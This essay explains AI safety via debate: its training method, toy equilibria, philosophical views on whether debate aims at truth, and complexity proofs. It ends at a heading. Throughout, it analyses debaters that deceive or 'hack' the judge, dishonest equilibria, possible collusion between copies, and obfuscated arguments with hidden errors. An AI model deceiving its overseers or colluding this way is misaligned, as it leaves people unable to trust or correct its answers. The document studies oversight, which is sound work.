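# Whether AI safety via debate aims at truth when each debater only aims to win

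## How debate training works and what its authors hoped for

AI safety via debate is a method of training AI systems to answer questions when people cannot easily check the answers. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and training rewards whichever debater the judge prefers. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

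The proposal starts from a limit on human feedback. People can train a system by demonstrating a task or, if they can't do it themselves, by rating the system's attempts. For example, someone who can't do a backflip can still train a robot to do one, because they can tell a good backflip from a bad one. But some answers look right and contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw. Because its objection might also be wrong, the first system should have a chance to reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the person can judge.

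The developers want debate training to produce true and useful answers, but a debater's reward depends only on who wins. A false answer that convinces the judge is rewarded the same as a true one. Irving acknowledged this in a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), saying, "Maybe winning the game is not exactly aligned." The blog post that announced the method, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), also warned that a debate was not guaranteed to end in correct statements. If debate training does produce true answers, something other than the debaters' reward must explain it, perhaps the competition between them, the judge, or the people who set the competition up.

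### The rules of the 2018 game

The simplest version of the game has five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning.

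The procedure refers to truth only in the fourth step, through the judge's instructions. Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge that the winner is "the agent who said the most useful true thing". A judge can follow that instruction only as far as they can tell what is true, so the reward goes to the debater they believe said the most useful true thing. A debater can therefore win by exploiting the judge's errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

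Human judges are also expensive. The 2018 paper therefore proposes training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. This works only if judging is easier than debating. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he considered this unresolved, and that if the judge model must reach human level before anyone can train a debater against it, developers will have to solve much of the alignment problem before debate can help.

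### A method of training

In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model act many times, scores the results, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In debate training, the actions are statements in a debate and the score comes from the verdict.

The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself. Usually one network plays both sides under different prompts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from Google DeepMind. One model plays both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution. Each training batch contains games from both roles, and all of them update the same weights, while the judge model never changes. Saying that a debater wants to win is therefore a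 little loose, because the same network wins and loses each game, and it learns to defend answers as well as attack them.

Irving and colleagues had the debaters share weights because if Alice were much stronger than Bob, she could tell lies that he had no hope of refuting. Self-play keeps the two roughly level as the model improves. However, one reply in *AI Safety via Debate*, a discussion thread where readers put questions to the authors, points out that a single model may still be better at arguing one side of a question than the other.

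In the DeepMind experiment, the judge model votes eight times on each exchange, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The rewards add up to one, so the game is technically constant-sum rather than zero-sum. This doesn't affect strategy, because subtracting one half from every reward would make the total zero, and lowering all of a player's possible rewards by the same amount doesn't change its best choice.

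After training, developers can use the model without holding a debate. They can ask it a question and take its opening answer, stopping after the second step of the game. Irving described this to the Future of Life Institute as the simplest of three options. Developers could also have the model play a thousand debates against itself before settling on an answer, or a person who cared a great deal about the question could act as judge and explore the arguments. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose continuing the training during deployment, with debates about the system's answers and actions and regular retraining on the results. They propose this because a model that debated honestly in training might stop doing so once conditions change.

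A user who sees only the opening answer has no opposing debater to point out its mistakes, so they rely on the model having learnt from past debates to give answers that would hold up in a debate.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

The 2018 paper illustrates the game with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge should not stop the debate earlier, because each of these replies could have reversed the verdict.

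The debaters could say many things about vacations, such as that Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, or Hawaii is warm and Americans don't need a passport to go there, but most of them never come up. All the possible answers, objections and replies form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. That path can represent the whole tree if both debaters are strong, because each picks the most damaging reply it can find. If Bob loses after pressing his best objection to Alaska, his other objections would presumably have done no better. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which moves are good, even though the players try almost none of the possible continuations.

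For the same reason, a debater cannot change its answer during the debate. If Alice responds to Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Bob should win, since Bali was enough to defeat her original answer, Alaska.

An even shorter version shows most clearly how competition could produce a true answer. Suppose the judge can correctly rank any two destinations. If Alice names anything but the best place, Bob can name a better one and win. Alice can therefore win only by naming the best place at the start, even though neither debater cares where the traveller goes. This depends on Bob being able to find the better place, and Irving gave the Future of Life Institute an example of how that can fail. If Alice claims that there are no black swans, and only one exists in the world, Bob has to find it.

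The passport exchange is a less convincing example of skilled play. A reader in the discussion thread asked why Alice would raise the passport when she knew Bob had a good reply. Irving called the exchange "overly simple" and agreed that nobody yet had a satisfying account of what near-optimal debates would look like.

### The central claim and three hopes

Everything so far assumes that the debater who is right tends to have the better argument. Irving and colleagues state this as their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The idea is that a liar has to defend a whole story, while the opponent needs to refute only one part of it. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who falsely claims that quantum computers can solve every problem in the class NP (problems whose solutions are easy to check). The opponent asks for the algorithm.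 The liar must then admit to having none or make one up, and an invented algorithm has details that the opponent can attack. Irving and colleagues present the claim as an empirical one, which may hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

The easiest way to see how the claim would affect training is through a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. As Buhl and colleagues make explicit, a strategy here is a model's whole way of debating across all questions, not its choice of moves in one debate. In a toy game, two debaters, Alice and Bob, each either tell the truth or lie. If both do the same, each wins half the time. If only one tells the truth, suppose the judge sides with that debater 80 percent of the time. Each cell of the table gives Alice's chance of winning and then Bob's, using these invented numbers.

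| | Bob tells the truth | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Alice lies** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

When both debaters tell the truth, one that switches to lying cuts its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.2, so joint honesty is an equilibrium. It is the only one, because in every other outcome a lying debater would do better by telling the truth. Now suppose the judge sides with the truthful debater only 40 percent of the time. A debater that switches from truth to lying then raises its chance from 0.5 to 0.6, and joint lying becomes the only equilibrium, even though the debaters' motives are the same. In this toy game, the central claim amounts to assuming that the judge sides with the truthful debater more than half the time. In real debates, that rate also changes during training, as the model gets better at both lying and refuting.

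Irving and colleagues based three hopes on their claim. The first was that in every Nash equilibrium of the game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, each searching for details and counterarguments that the other has missed. This must hold in every equilibrium because training might otherwise settle in a dishonest one. The paper supports this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, in which ideal debaters allow a limited judge to settle questions far harder than any it could settle alone.

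They also hoped that self-play could find such an equilibrium, at least approximately, through gradient descent, the standard method of improving a network by making many small adjustments to its weights. Training would then have to stay near the equilibrium, and they worried that honest debaters might lose the ability to expose lies. Theorists have paid too little attention to whether training can do this. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) complain that earlier work mostly analysed the game for a judge whose standards the debaters already know, and largely ignored that debate is a training protocol. There may be a winning honest strategy that no learner can find. Buhl and colleagues likewise treat "training has reached an approximate equilibrium" as a separate claim that a developer would have to defend with evidence.

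The remaining hope was that debaters at equilibrium would be about as strong as AI systems trained with no safety measures. Whether debate leads to truth does not depend on this, but developers may not adopt a safe method that produces weaker systems. Debaters might well be weaker, since defending an answer before a judge can take more capacity than knowing it. The authors reply that looking for objections to one's own view is a good way to think, and that people may not want to rely on answers that nobody can explain.

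### "No one is forced to lie"

Unlike lawyers and competitive debaters, who are given a side, debaters in the 2018 game choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", Irving and colleagues describe two advantages of this freedom. Developers do not have to define in advance what fooling a human would mean, and they do not explicitly train a model to deceive. The freedom to choose also makes the honest corner of the toy table available to both debaters at once. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a later post on debate training, also relies on this freedom, in the hope that debaters who can choose a position will find a true one easier to defend. The post acknowledges that the training, by definition, encourages debaters to persuade the judge.

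If honesty wins, both debaters should open with the same answer, and a reader in the discussion thread asked what they would then debate. Irving replied that if both give the same true answer, the rest of the game does not matter. He was more concerned that debaters might prefer ties, so that each would want to repeat the other's answer even when it was slightly wrong.

Many later set-ups don't let debaters choose which answer to defend. Neither did the authors' own image experiment, which made one player honest and the other a liar. According to Kenton and colleagues, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) made debaters argue for the wrong answer half the time. A debater assigned the wrong answer cannot win by being honest about it. Such an experiment can measure whether the judge picks the true answer when a debater defends it, but it cannot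 show that a debater free to choose would defend the true answer.

Kenton and colleagues instead let Alice give any solution and always make Bob the critic. They tried two prompts for Bob, one that tells him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and one that tells him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Under both prompts, Bob's reward is the share of the judge's votes that Alice doesn't get, so he gains by making the judge doubt her solution even when it is correct.

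## What it would mean for debaters, the training process or the designers to aim at truth

Someone who says that debate aims at truth could mean any of three things. The first is that something in the arrangement has truth as its goal, and so would change its behaviour if that behaviour stopped leading to truth. The second is that something has the function of producing truth, because people designed or selected it for that purpose. The third is only that the process is truth-tracking, meaning that it reliably produces true answers under certain conditions, whether or not anything in it seeks them.

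*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water, but nobody put it there and it has no goal. Suppose a plumber picks out a similar rock and wedges it into another pipe. That rock has a function, and would still have one if it slipped and let the water through. Neither rock would do anything if its pipe became wider, but the plumber would fetch a bigger one, because the plumber's goal is to stop the water.

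The difference matters when conditions change. A process that merely tracks truth starts giving false answers when the conditions it depends on no longer hold, and nothing necessarily corrects it. If the process also has the function of producing truth, people can call the false answers a fault, but having that function doesn't correct them. Something with truth as its goal would at least try to correct the error, though it might lack the information or power to do so.

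### Five candidates

The aim could belong to a single debater, the pair of debaters, the training process, the judge or the designers.

The claim about function is the easiest of the three to settle, because designers can give a thing its function. Irving and colleagues built the game to get true answers, and so gave the debaters, the training process and the judge the function of helping to produce them. The designers themselves have this function only as a job, the way an employee does.

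Selection can also give something a function. Training strengthens habits of argument that win and weakens those that lose. If a debater learns to check its arithmetic, it keeps the habit because judges voted for the arguments it produced. Selection therefore gives the debater's habits the function of winning, while design gives the debater the function of producing truth. The debater can serve both functions as long as true answers win. If it learns to beat a judge with confident bluster, it does what training selected it to do but not what its designers built it for.

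Any of the candidates could also track truth, but the evidence would differ for each. A debater tracks truth if its opening answers are usually true. The pair and the judge together track truth if the right side usually wins. The training process tracks truth if its later checkpoints give true answers more often than its earlier ones, and the designers track truth if they tend to choose set-ups that work. One candidate can track truth even if another doesn't. For example, a judge might reliably pick the right winner in debates where half the opening answers are false, or a model might give true opening answers that a confused judge often rejects.

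### A causal test for goals

Goals are harder to establish. One standard is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton and colleagues) summarises it as the view that something is an agent if it is useful to understand its behaviour as an attempt to achieve an objective. By that standard, a debater that keeps winning with true answers might count as seeking truth, but it would count equally well as seeking votes, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour in front of a good judge. To tell them apart, someone has to change the connection between truth and votes.

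*Discovering Agents* proposes a test of this kind. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay as it is if the pipe grew, so it is not an agent under this definition.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. An experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time. Once the mouse has had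 a chance to learn this, it goes left, which is evidence that it had been going right to get the cheese.

The experimenter can also test whether the mouse cares about being in a particular square for its own sake. At first the mouse responds to changes in the ice, because the ice affects where it lands. If the experimenter then gives out cheese wherever the mouse stands, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to the ice, because its position was only a means of getting fed. Similarly, a debater may aim at truth only as a means of winning.

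The result of the test depends on what one counts as part of the system. A thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater as before even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy, or way of choosing actions. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes. Language models complicate this, since a finished model can respond to its prompt. A debater with fixed weights might argue differently if told that the judge had changed.

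### Replacing the judge

The same kind of experiment works for debate. If J(transcript) is Alice's share of the judge's votes, her reward is J(transcript) and Bob's is 1 − J(transcript). Neither formula contains a term for whether Alice's answer is true. The facts can still influence the reward, since no debater can exhibit a working algorithm that doesn't exist. But this helps the honest side only if the judge gives more votes to a debater who exhibits a working algorithm.

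To see how much depends on J, imagine two worlds in which the true answer to some question differs, but the judge would vote the same way on every possible transcript. If training uses the same initial weights, questions and random choices in both worlds, it will produce identical debaters. They will give the same answer to the question, so their answer will be false in at least one of the worlds.

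Suppose a new judge prefers a popular falsehood. The question is whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. The answer is no, but many people believe it is yes, and this judge gives "yes" 80 percent of the votes when one debater answers "yes" and the other "no". In the toy game of truth-tellers and liars, that is enough to make both debaters lying the only equilibrium.

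| Candidate | Response to the new judge |
|---|---|
| One debater, weights fixed | Argues as before, unless its prompt mentions the change |
| One debater, still in training | Learns to defend "yes" |
| The pair | Both debaters come to prefer "yes", and their rewards still add up to one |
| The training process | Adjusts the weights towards whatever wins the new judge's votes |
| The original judge | No longer takes part |
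| The designers | Bring the original judge back, if they want truth and notice the problem |

The entries for training assume that training works well enough to find what the new judge likes. If it does, the training process passes the causal test for agency, but it adapts to votes rather than to truth. The same procedure that moved it towards "no" under the old judge would move it towards "yes" under the new one.

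Replacing the judge cannot show what the original judge was aiming at, so finding that out takes a separate experiment. Suppose someone shows the judge that a certain style of argument has repeatedly fooled them. A human judge who is trying to reward "the most useful true thing" would start to distrust that style. A judge model with fixed weights, like the one in Google DeepMind's experiment with Alice and Bob, would go on voting as before. Such a model has the function of recognising good answers but not the goal. If developers trained it to predict human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested, even its training pushed it towards agreement with people, and towards truth only where those people were right.

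The designers are the clearest case of the three, because they would change course if they noticed that an answer was false. The difficulty is noticing. Anyone can look up the claim about the Great Wall, but debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't easily check. Designers most need debate to work on those questions, yet they are least able to act on their goal there, because they might see only persuasive debates and confident verdicts. They can test the set-up on questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over to harder ones.

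A debater that argues for false answers once a bad judge replaces the old one may still have been a good source of truth before the change. Similarly, repainting the scale on a thermometer makes its new readings wrong but gives no reason to doubt the earlier ones. The experiment shows that the debater's training did not ultimately reward truth, but not how often real judges resemble the bad one. Most real judges will be reliable on some subjects and gullible on others.

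There are four main positions on where truth-seeking lies in debate, and each of them can accept these results.

### Truth as each debater's means to winning

If honesty is the way to win, which was the hope in "AI safety via debate" (2018), debaters do aim at truth, in the way that the mouse aims at the right-hand square. This can hold even though truth is not part of the reward, because a debater that loses by getting its facts wrong has a reason to get them right next time.

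But a debater can have an interest in knowing the truth without having an interest in saying it. A debater facing the judge who believes the wall is visible still benefits from accurate beliefs about what the judge thinks, what evidence the opponent could produce, and which facts would expose the lie. So the debater may go on seeking true beliefs while asserting something false. A debater can also repeat a true answer only because it is popular. True answers are therefore weak evidence that a model cares about truth, and we can't infer with much confidence that a model will say what it knows. The difference between knowing and saying matters in practice because the user sees only what the model says.

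A debater that wants truth only as a means to winning also has a reason to stop looking for it once finding more wouldn't improve its chances of winning. For example, if neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flaw in a nearly correct proof, the debater gains nothing by fixing it.

Some debaters might value honesty for its own sake, perhaps because of earlier training. Such a model would keep telling the new judge that the wall is invisible from the Moon, and keep losing. After each loss, training would adjust the weights slightly away from that answer. The model would pass the judge-swap test at first, but how long its honesty would last is an empirical question.

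### Truth as an aim of the joint process

Another view is that the exchange itself aims at truth. Neither debater needs to care about the right answer, or even know all the reasons for it, because each exposes weaknesses that the other would rather hide. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend a similar idea about organisations in *Group Agency* (2011). They argue that a group such as a company can be an agent in its own right if it forms beliefs and goals as a group and acts on them, even if its members have quite different reasons for taking part.

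The pair of debaters is a poor candidate for this, because the two of them have no common reward to pursue. Their rewards add up to J + (1 − J) = 1 after every transcript. A team that tried to maximise this total would have no reason to prefer a true answer to a false one, or any sentence to any other. Giving one debater's reward more weight doesn't help. If Alice's reward counts for w and Bob's for 1 − w, the weighted total is

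wJ + (1 − w)(1 − J) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)J.

When w is one half, the total is constant. When w is larger, the total rises with J, so the supposed team wants Alice to win, and when w is smaller, it wants Bob to win. The debaters also cannot find a change that benefits them both, since whatever one gains the other loses.

Self-play does not get around this, even though a single network plays both sides, because that network collects a total reward of one from each game, whoever wins. Training improves its play in each role, but the combined updates need not raise any single score. This argument covers only the reward. Two copies of a network might share an interest that came from something other than the reward, which is why collusion is a worry.

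Formal methods can make the two debaters look more like a single agent than they are. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions together when they respond to the same objective. It merges a human and a robot assistant with a shared objective into one agent, which Kenton and colleagues count as a mistake. It would apparently merge the debaters too if a modeller drew one variable for the verdict instead of a separate reward for each debater, because both adapt to how the judge decides, even though they argue for opposite verdicts. The paper acknowledges that its results depend on which variables the modeller includes.

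Defenders of a joint aim can also appeal to that flexibility. *Discovering Agents* analyses a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates how good they are. A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different objectives, while a coarser model contains only one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both as accurate. One could likewise treat the debaters, the judge and the training process as a single system and look for the aim there. Yet with the new judge in place, this larger system would settle on "yes". It would correct itself towards truth only if it also included people who would remove the judge, and then the goal would come from them.

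### Truth as an aim of the designers and the judge

Perhaps, then, the purpose of the practice is truth even though the players' purpose is to win. People often adopt a goal for the sake of something else. Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, builds on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A basketball player who only wanted the ball to go through the hoop could use a ladder on an empty court. Players accept the goal and the rules that make it harder because they want the activity that results.

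Nguyen uses this to separate two reasons for trying to win. An achievement player wants the victory itself or something that follows from it, such as money. A striving player takes on the goal of winning temporarily, for the sake of the struggle. Nguyen played racquetball with his spouse for health and enjoyment, and tried hard to win each match. But he says he might sensibly refuse free lessons, because they would make the matches one-sided. That choice, made outside the game, would show that winning was not his ultimate aim.

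A person could debate in the same spirit, arguing wholeheartedly for one side to find out which side is right. Aiming to win therefore doesn't exclude aiming at truth. It may even help to forget the larger purpose for a while. Nguyen notes that a player who always kept that purpose in mind would have a reason to put off winning to prolong the game. Similarly, a debater who kept wondering whether its side deserved to win might press its objections less hard and leave weak points unexamined.

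Nguyen's reasons for playing racquetball came from his life outside the game, whereas debate training rewards a model for winning without giving it a further reason to want to win. Debate divides the two levels of motivation that Nguyen describes in one person between the designers, who want truth, and the debaters, who learn to win. Game design often works this way. Nguyen cites the board-game designer Reiner Knizia, who considers the scoring system (J, in debate) his most important resource because it creates the players' motivations.

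Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, makes a related distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. We explain why a particular man went to jail by saying that he robbed a bank and a court found him guilty, but we explain why people put each other in jail at all by saying that it protects society. The judge who sentences the man considers what he did, while the legislator who writes the law considers its future effects. People inside a practice can't appeal directly to its purpose. Rawls says that a batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole would seem to be joking.

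Debate fits this pattern fairly well. The designers, like legislators, choose the rules to get true answers. A debater attacks the claim about Bali because the attack may win, just as a lawyer may argue only for the client while serving a system meant to find the truth. The judge is a special case, because judges are instructed to reward the most useful true thing, which makes truth part of their own role.

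The comparison is limited because Rawls was writing about people who know the rules and understand the positions they hold, whereas a network has only been adjusted by training. More importantly, a practice can have a good purpose and still fail. Rawls illustrates this with an invented institution called "telishment", in which officials may secretly frame an innocent person when they think it will benefit society. He argues that nothing would keep the officials in check and citizens could never tell whether a convict was guilty, so the institution would probably fail by its own standard. Designers of debate likewise need to explain how it would operate in practice. Their wish for truth justifies the rules only if debates under those rules, before the judges they actually have, tend to end in truth.

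### Truth as a by-product

The remaining position is that true answers could emerge from debate even if nothing seeks them. The model for this is Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue private gain in a market can end up serving the common good. In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason*, Ullmann-Margalit (1997) distinguishes aggregative invisible-hand explanations, which show how many separate actions add up to a pattern, from evolutionary ones, which show how selection preserves a pattern.

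*Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren 1987) examines her earlier account of both kinds. Curren's main example of the aggregative kind is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, half of them black and half white, live in a row of houses in random order. Each wants only to avoid being in the minority among their nearest neighbours, and anyone who is dissatisfied moves to the closest place where they would not be. After two rounds of moves everyone is satisfied, and the row has divided into six segregated clusters that nobody set out to create.

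The shortest version of the vacation game has an explanation of this form, since Alice names the best destination because Bob could otherwise suggest a better one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a comparable argument about science in 1990. Scientists who want credit for themselves may spread out across rival theories, because those who work on a popular theory must share the credit with more people. The scientific community can then do better than if everyone worked on the most likely theory. In both cases the good result depends on how others hand out the rewards. As in Schelling's model, the same sort of mechanism can just as easily produce something that nobody wants, and with the wrong judge, competition would lead both debaters to the same falsehood.

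Truth in debate would also probably not be a pure by-product. According to Curren, Ullmann-Margalit's original account required that the people involved neither foresee nor intend the result. He thinks this is too strict, because someone might foresee a market price, or even try to bring it about, without being able to affect it. He requires only that no person or group combine the foresight, effort and power to produce the outcome. The debaters could meet that condition, but the designers of a successful debate system would not, because they would have predicted the result, worked for it and had at least some power to bring it about.

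Curren also objects that an account of how a pattern arose doesn't explain why it lasts. He argues that explaining this requires knowing how the parts of the system work together, as one would explain an engine by what the carburettor and the ignition each contribute. The objection applies to debate training, since someone could trace how honest answers came to win the first ten thousand games and still have no reason to expect them to keep winning over the next ten thousand.

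An evolutionary explanation would fill this gap if selection favoured truth. In an example that Curren discusses, the Hopi keep their rain ceremonies because these bring scattered members of the group together, whatever their effect on the rain. Curren doubts that such explanations work well for societies. Debate training does involve real selection, but the judge's votes determine what is selected. Only the developers can select for truth itself, by discarding checkpoints and set-ups that give false answers, and only where they can check the answers. Ullmann-Margalit argues that conservatives who invoke the invisible hand against social planners are confusing her two models. An optimist about debate could make a similar mistake by showing that competition produces some outcome and assuming that whatever survives must be true.

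Someone who holds the by-product view has to say exactly which conditions make competition between debaters produce true answers, and show that training reaches those conditions and stays there. They don't have to claim anything about what debaters want.

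## Proofs that honest argument wins at equilibrium

Theorists have tried to state those conditions exactly and to prove that they are enough. Most of their work uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory solving a problem takes. In these proofs, an honest debater gives the true answer and defends it with true claims, and the judge is either a simple program or a source of correct human verdicts. The proofs assume that the debaters already play well.

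### Why a second debater helps a weak judge

Complexity theorists treat a problem as manageable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as n² or n³ for a question n bits long. Irving and colleagues give the judge this much computing power and the debaters an unlimited amount. They then compare what the judge can settle alone and with the debaters' help.

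A judge working alone can answer only questions it can solve in polynomial time. If one adviser may offer a solution, the judge can also deal with problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a very large sudoku. With two opposing debaters, the judge can answer still harder questions. Suppose Alice makes a statement, Bob replies and the judge decides. Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a statement that wins against every possible reply. In a longer debate, she needs an opening statement that leaves her with a good response to anything Bob says, and so on to the end. Deciding who is right is then equivalent to deciding who can force a win in a game.

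Questions of this form cover PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Many extremely long calculations qualify, because a computer can reuse its memory. For example, it can go through 2¹⁰⁰ numbers one by one while storing only the current number and a running total.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proves that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which debate produces the right answer if both debaters play optimally. The proof is short because theorists already knew how to turn every problem in PSPACE into a game of alternating moves. One such problem is whether the first player can win a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Two perfect players could settle this by playing, and a beginner who knew the rules could count the score.

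Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect any trainable network to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem shows that a weak judge need not limit debate.

### Counting primes by halving

The mechanism is easier to see in a debate about how many prime numbers a range contains. The judge can easily test whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers up to n bits long. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two halves add up to the total. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue until a single number remains.

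Take the numbers from 1 to 16. Six of them are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her counts for the halves | True counts | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. Alice could have placed her extra prime elsewhere, but she couldn't have avoided making a false claim. If the counts for both halves of a range were right, they would add up to the right total, so if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The same holds at every split, until the false claim is about a single number that the judge can test.

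If Alice starts with six and splits it truthfully, her count for every half that Bob could challenge is correct, and so is her claim about the last number. Any other total loses to an opponent who plays well, so six is her only safe answer, even though she doesn't care how many primes there are. The debate also stays short, because it takes 4 splits to get from 16 numbers to one, and only 100 to get there from 2¹⁰⁰.

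But Bob has to play well. If he challenges 1–8 in the first round, Alice's count of four is correct and she wins with a false total. The judge also has to be right about the last step. If the judge believed that 15 was prime, Alice could safely defend only a total of seven, and the correct total of six would lose.

A dishonest debater can also exploit the ambiguity of ordinary language. Alice could falsely claim that there are five primes between 0 and 10, with three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10, and then count 5 in whichever half Bob challenges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by adding cross-examination. Bob may question an earlier copy of Alice, which doesn't know which half he will challenge, and quote its answer to the judge.

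The judge needs to read very little of such a debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, across the question and transcript, to reach the right verdict. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob writes down the position of a faulty one. The judge reads that position, Alice's result for the step and its two inputs. For m steps, this comes to log₂ m + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps.

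One paper proves that, for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Its estimate for a million-bit question is around 20 bits, ignoring constants. A check with a trillion steps would raise the bound to 43 bits, which is still tiny. However, the proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

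### When the honest debater can't do the work

Real debaters have limited computing power, which can put the honest one at a disadvantage. Alice can make up a total without calculating anything, but to refute it Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he has to count primes himself. According to Irving and colleagues, the best known method takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of up to n bits, or about 10¹⁵ steps when n is 100 and 10³⁰ when n is 200. In this case it is easier to lie than to refute a lie, which is the reverse of the central claim of debate.

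*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that remove this disadvantage for some problems. The honest debater can always win with a polynomial amount of work, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. However, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob rechecks the steps and points to one that fails, and a person judges only that step.

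Bob only has to search what Alice has written, so his work depends on the length of her argument. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice lie, because an argument for a false conclusion must contain a false step. The number of human judgements stays the same as the argument grows. In the paper's example, a model drafts a long contract in which one misplaced comma could cost millions, and a human rater reads only a small, fixed number of its sentences.

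This work also gives a reason for having an opponent. A well-known theorem shows that a polynomial-time judge can check any answer in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted adviser, but it relies on a mathematically exact definition of a correct answer. Human judgement is more like a black box, which one can consult but can't look inside. When the calculation depends on a black box, the theorem fails, and questioning one adviser is not enough in general. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover efficient checking by making two advisers compete.

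The weakness of the 2023 protocols is the length of the written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument detailed enough for a person to judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when another AI could follow a short version.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

One way to save work is to spell out only the parts in dispute, as in the prime-counting game. Barnes and Christiano found a serious problem with this approach in trial debates between people, which they reported in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

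One of their examples concerns a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. Both debaters know from a fast test that she is wrong, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. RSA encryption depends on this difficulty. Alice divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which. Whichever range he challenges, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones, and a single wrong guess loses him the debate.

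A real judge could run the fast test, but the example stands for questions where the debaters have good grounds for an answer and cannot convey them to the judge. The judge also can't take Bob's word that there must be an error somewhere, because Bob could say the same about any true argument.

Bob loses here even though both debaters know the right answer and he has every incentive to defend it. Alice doesn't have to be cleverer than Bob to win, since neither of them knows where her error is. Competition between equally able debaters is therefore not enough to make the truth win, because the outcome also depends on what the rules require Bob to do.

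### Prover-estimator debate

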